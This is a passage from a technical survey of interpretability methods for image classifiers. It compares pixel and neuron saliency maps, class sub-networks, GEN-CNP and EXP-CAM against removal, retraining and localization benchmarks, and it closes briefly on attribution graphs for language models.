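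Khakzar and colleagues give a better argument for working with neurons when scoring pixels. Removing one pixel from a picture of a dog hardly changes the classifier's output, because the rest of the dog is still there, so scores for single pixels can understate the importance of the whole dog. A neuron responds to a group of pixels that tend to occur together. Zero is also a more natural baseline for a neuron than for a pixel, because an inactive neuron usually means its feature is absent, while a black pixel may be part of the object.

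### Removing pixels, randomising weights and retraining

Khakzar and colleagues tested the maps in three ways. The first is the removal test described earlier, which removes the pixels with the lowest scores first. A map does better on this test when the full model's output changes less.

In the second test, they removed the pixels that the map ranked as most important, up to 90% of the image, and trained a new network on the altered pictures. If the new network is still accurate, the map has missed informative pixels. Without retraining, the output may change only because the network has never seen pictures with holes in them.

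The table gives the area under the curve for both tests, and lower is better in every column. Birdsnap is a dataset of bird photographs. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back to the pixels. The pathways in the table come from integrated gradients.

| Map | Removal, ImageNet | Removal, Birdsnap | Retraining, CIFAR-10 | Retraining, Birdsnap |
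|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.046 | 0.090 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.044 | 0.085 | 0.702 | 0.243 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.041 | 0.090 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| Pathway gradient, smoothed | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.524 | 0.090 |

The bird photographs and the retraining test confirm the earlier ImageNet result that scoring neurons works better than scoring pixels directly. They also confirm that the pathway gradient only matches Grad-CAM without smoothing and beats it with smoothing. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so these scores depend partly on the shape of the map. The pathway gradient's main advantage is its finer detail, since Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse map from the last convolutional layer.

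The retraining test is also indirect, because it evaluates a different network. Suppose the original network recognises a bird by its beak alone, although the bird's feet are equally informative. A correct map marks the beak. When the beak is removed, the new network learns to use the feet and stays accurate, so the correct map scores poorly.

The third test checks whether a map depends on the network's weights. Khakzar and colleagues replaced the weights of a ResNet-50 with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output down, and compared the maps before and after on 1,000 ImageNet images. The pathway gradient's maps changed, as they should, though they report the result only as curves. Earlier work had found that guided backpropagation produces much the same map with random weights, so it can't be explaining what the network learned. Passing the test doesn't show that a map marks the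 right pixels, because any map that depends heavily on the weights will change.

A single map combines everything that supported the class. Lim and colleagues instead start a separate path from each selected neuron in an upper layer and make a map for each path. In a picture with several objects, different paths can lead to different objects. Unlike a single map, these maps link the pixels to particular parts of the network.

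### Sharper maps from class sub-networks

Wang, Hu and Su used class sub-networks to improve existing maps by applying each mapping method, unchanged, to the gated sub-network of the class in question instead of the full model. To measure the effect, they turned the maps into boxes and compared them with boxes people drew around the objects in ImageNet's validation images. They tuned the cut-off for each method on 5,000 other images, separately for the full model and the sub-networks. The table gives the localization error (the share of images where the box was wrong) with the full model and then with the sub-network.

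| Map | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (saliency) | 46.1% → 44.8% | 48.0% → 44.2% | 49.2% → 41.6% |
| Deconvolution | 49.6% → 47.0% | 49.9% → 46.9% | 47.3% → 50.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 43.1% → 42.2% | 41.7% → 40.8% | 47.5% → 40.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 54.1% → 51.5% | 49.2% → 46.9% | 42.6% → 45.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 43.0% → 42.7% | 43.1% → 41.1% | 47.6% → 41.9% |
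| SmoothGrad | 48.7% → 47.0% | 53.6% → 47.8% | 52.4% → 52.0% |

The error fell in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and the average drop over all 18 was 2.4 points. It rose for Grad-CAM and deconvolution on ResNet-50, the two most accurate methods on the full network. Wang, Hu and Su don't explain these exceptions.

The gates evidently remove some signals that have little to do with the object. But the experiment did not compare them with gates of the same size from another class or with random gates, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing the right channels for the class. The gates also had extra training on 1,000 images of the class, which may make the sub-network respond to the object more selectively than the full model does. In that case, the map would improve for a reason unrelated to how the full model decides.

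### Why good localization can mislead

A map of the sub-network can locate the object more accurately than a map of the full network while describing the full network less accurately. In the small network at (1, 0.4), let x2 again stand for the object and x1 for the background, and suppose each map shows only pixels that raise the class logit. For logit A, the full network's gradient is (3, −3), so its map marks only the background. The gradient of the sub-network of a1, a2 and b1 is (1, 1), so its map marks the object too. The sub-network's map would score better on localization, even though strengthening the object slightly would lower A in the full network.

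Guided backpropagation illustrates the problem in real networks. With class sub-networks, it had the lowest localization error of the six methods on all three networks. Yet its maps change little when the weights are random, and it did little better than the plain gradient in the removal and retraining tests. Khakzar and colleagues note that it largely reconstructs the image, and a reconstruction with clear outlines can locate objects well regardless of what the network has learned.

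A correct explanation can also fail a localization test. When a classifier mistakes huskies for wolves because of snow, a correct map should mark the snow, but comparing the map with a box around the animal would count this as a mistake. Localization is a fair test of an explanation only when there is independent evidence that the model uses the object.

### Pathways predicted by a second network

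The methods so far extract a sub-network by searching or tracing. GEN-CNP, which Lin, Bao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, trains a second network to predict it:

1. Run an image through the classifier and record the activations in every layer.
2. Compress each layer's activations to the same size with a small convolutional network.
3. Feed all of them together into a shared network that computes importance scores, so that information about the class from the later layers can influence the selection in the earlier ones.
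4. Enlarge the scores to the original size of each layer and round them to 0 or 1, which gives a mask over individual neurons.

The training penalises large masks, as well as any difference between the predictions of the masked classifier and those of the full one. Because the penalty applies to each image, the size of the pathway can vary from image to image, while older methods keep the same share of neurons for every image.

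The pathways preserve accuracy well. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet scored 77.1% with them and 77.5% without, and VGG-11 scored 92.1% with them and 92.6% without. They preserve confidence less well. Averaged over all the AlexNet images, increases in confidence contributed 14.7 points and decreases 14.4, so the average change in either direction was roughly 29 points. With the gates of Wang, Su and colleagues, at the same average size, it was about 61 points. A faithful pathway would leave confidence unchanged, though Lin and colleagues count the increases as a success.

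They also want pathways for images of the same class to resemble each other. On CIFAR-10, the overlap was 18% for AlexNet and 40% for VGG-11, compared with 16% and 22% for the gates. They conclude that GEN-CNP finds more of the neurons relevant to a class. But a network trained on the whole dataset may make similar predictions for similar images, and the overlap figures don't include pairs from different classes. In AlexNet's first layer, the predicted importance scores varied 88% less than the original features within a class, but also 26% less between classes, so part of the similarity there isn't specific to the class.

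### Transferring a pathway to other images

If the pathways of a class have enough in common, the pathways from a few images might explain the other images too. Lin and colleagues take a sample of images from the class, keep the neurons that appear in more than a chosen share of their pathways, and apply this class pathway to other images of the class. In AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the class pathway classified 100% of the images correctly, even when it came from only a tenth of the class's images.

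The full network gets 77.5% of the same images right, so the transferred pathway can't be reproducing its decisions. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pathway leaves out noisy neurons. A simpler explanation is that the experimenter uses the correct label to choose the pathway, which then favours that class, as the cat circuit may have done. Gates that start at random values also scored 100%, although Khakzar and colleagues had found that such gates select very different neurons from those active in the full model. Success in this test is therefore little evidence that a pathway explains the full network's decisions.

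A removal test distinguishes GEN-CNP pathways from those obtained with randomly initialized gates. In VGG-11 on ImageNet, removing the GEN-CNP pathways left accuracy below 0.2%, whereas removing the others left about 89%. So the neurons that GEN-CNP selects are at least necessary.

The ImageNet results need caution, however, because Lin and colleagues trained and tested these classifiers on the same validation images, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The networks reach 99.9% accuracy mostly by memorising, and a memorised image may have an unusual pathway. Transfer failed almost completely on ImageNet, with accuracy close to zero for every method once the class pathway included only neurons used by more than 30% of the images in AlexNet, or 40% in VGG-11.

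### Matching the activations of the original image

*EXP-CAM* begins with the pixels and looks at the internal parts afterwards. For each image, it trains a small network from scratch, within seconds, to produce a mask that keeps some pixels and blacks out the rest. The training rewards masks that

- leave the classifier's activations and predicted probabilities close to those for the original image;
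- cover a small, connected area;
- keep the prediction when random noise fills the removed area.

Matching the activations is meant to exclude masks that give the right class through different internal activations. The method then runs the masked image through the classifier, keeps the most active channels in each block, and connects them according to the size of the weights and activations between them.

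Some masks are very small. A ResNet-18 still recognised an Entlebucher, a breed of dog, from about 5% of the pixels. Other masks help explain mistakes. When the classifier mistook a wooden toilet seat for a paintbrush, the mask kept the decorative print on the seat. In another picture of a dog, the mask kept the leash as well as the animal, which suggests that the classifier had learned to associate the two.

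These masks show which pixels are enough for the prediction, but the classifier may have used others as well. Masking out the background raised the Entlebucher's probability from 0.26 to 0.53, a considerable change even though the label stayed the same. *EXP-CAM* presents this as an improvement, but it also suggests that the background partly explains why the probability was so low for the original photograph.

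The size of the mask also depends on settings chosen for each image. On EfficientNet, the weight given to keeping the mask small was 15 for a house finch and 80 for a window shade. With weaker settings, a mask in another example grew to cover the whole dog. The paper compares its masks with those from other methods on selected pictures and doesn't report average scores over a dataset. It leaves guaranteeing that the masks are minimal to future work.

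The circuits are less informative than the masks. They describe the masked image, which may activate different channels from the original despite the matching. The paper calls a circuit sufficient for the prediction but reports no test that runs the selected channels alone. The connection scores also ignore the sign of the weights, so a graph built from them can't explain why one class scored higher than another. At (1, 0.4) in the small network, for example, the supporting link from a1 to b2 would score 1 and the suppressing link from a2 would score 0.8, and the scores wouldn't show that the two links have opposite effects.

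### Single outputs in language models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic trace single outputs of language models with attribution graphs. They replace the model's MLP blocks with transcoders and record how the transcoders' features contribute to the next word. For an 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts, so each graph includes error terms for the difference. The graphs also leave out suppressed features and take the attention patterns as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the attention patterns. Complete accounts have proved difficult, and Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team now prioritizes safety work that can have an effect immediately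 or within 6 to 18 months. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in image and language models can be understood without replacements such as transcoders.
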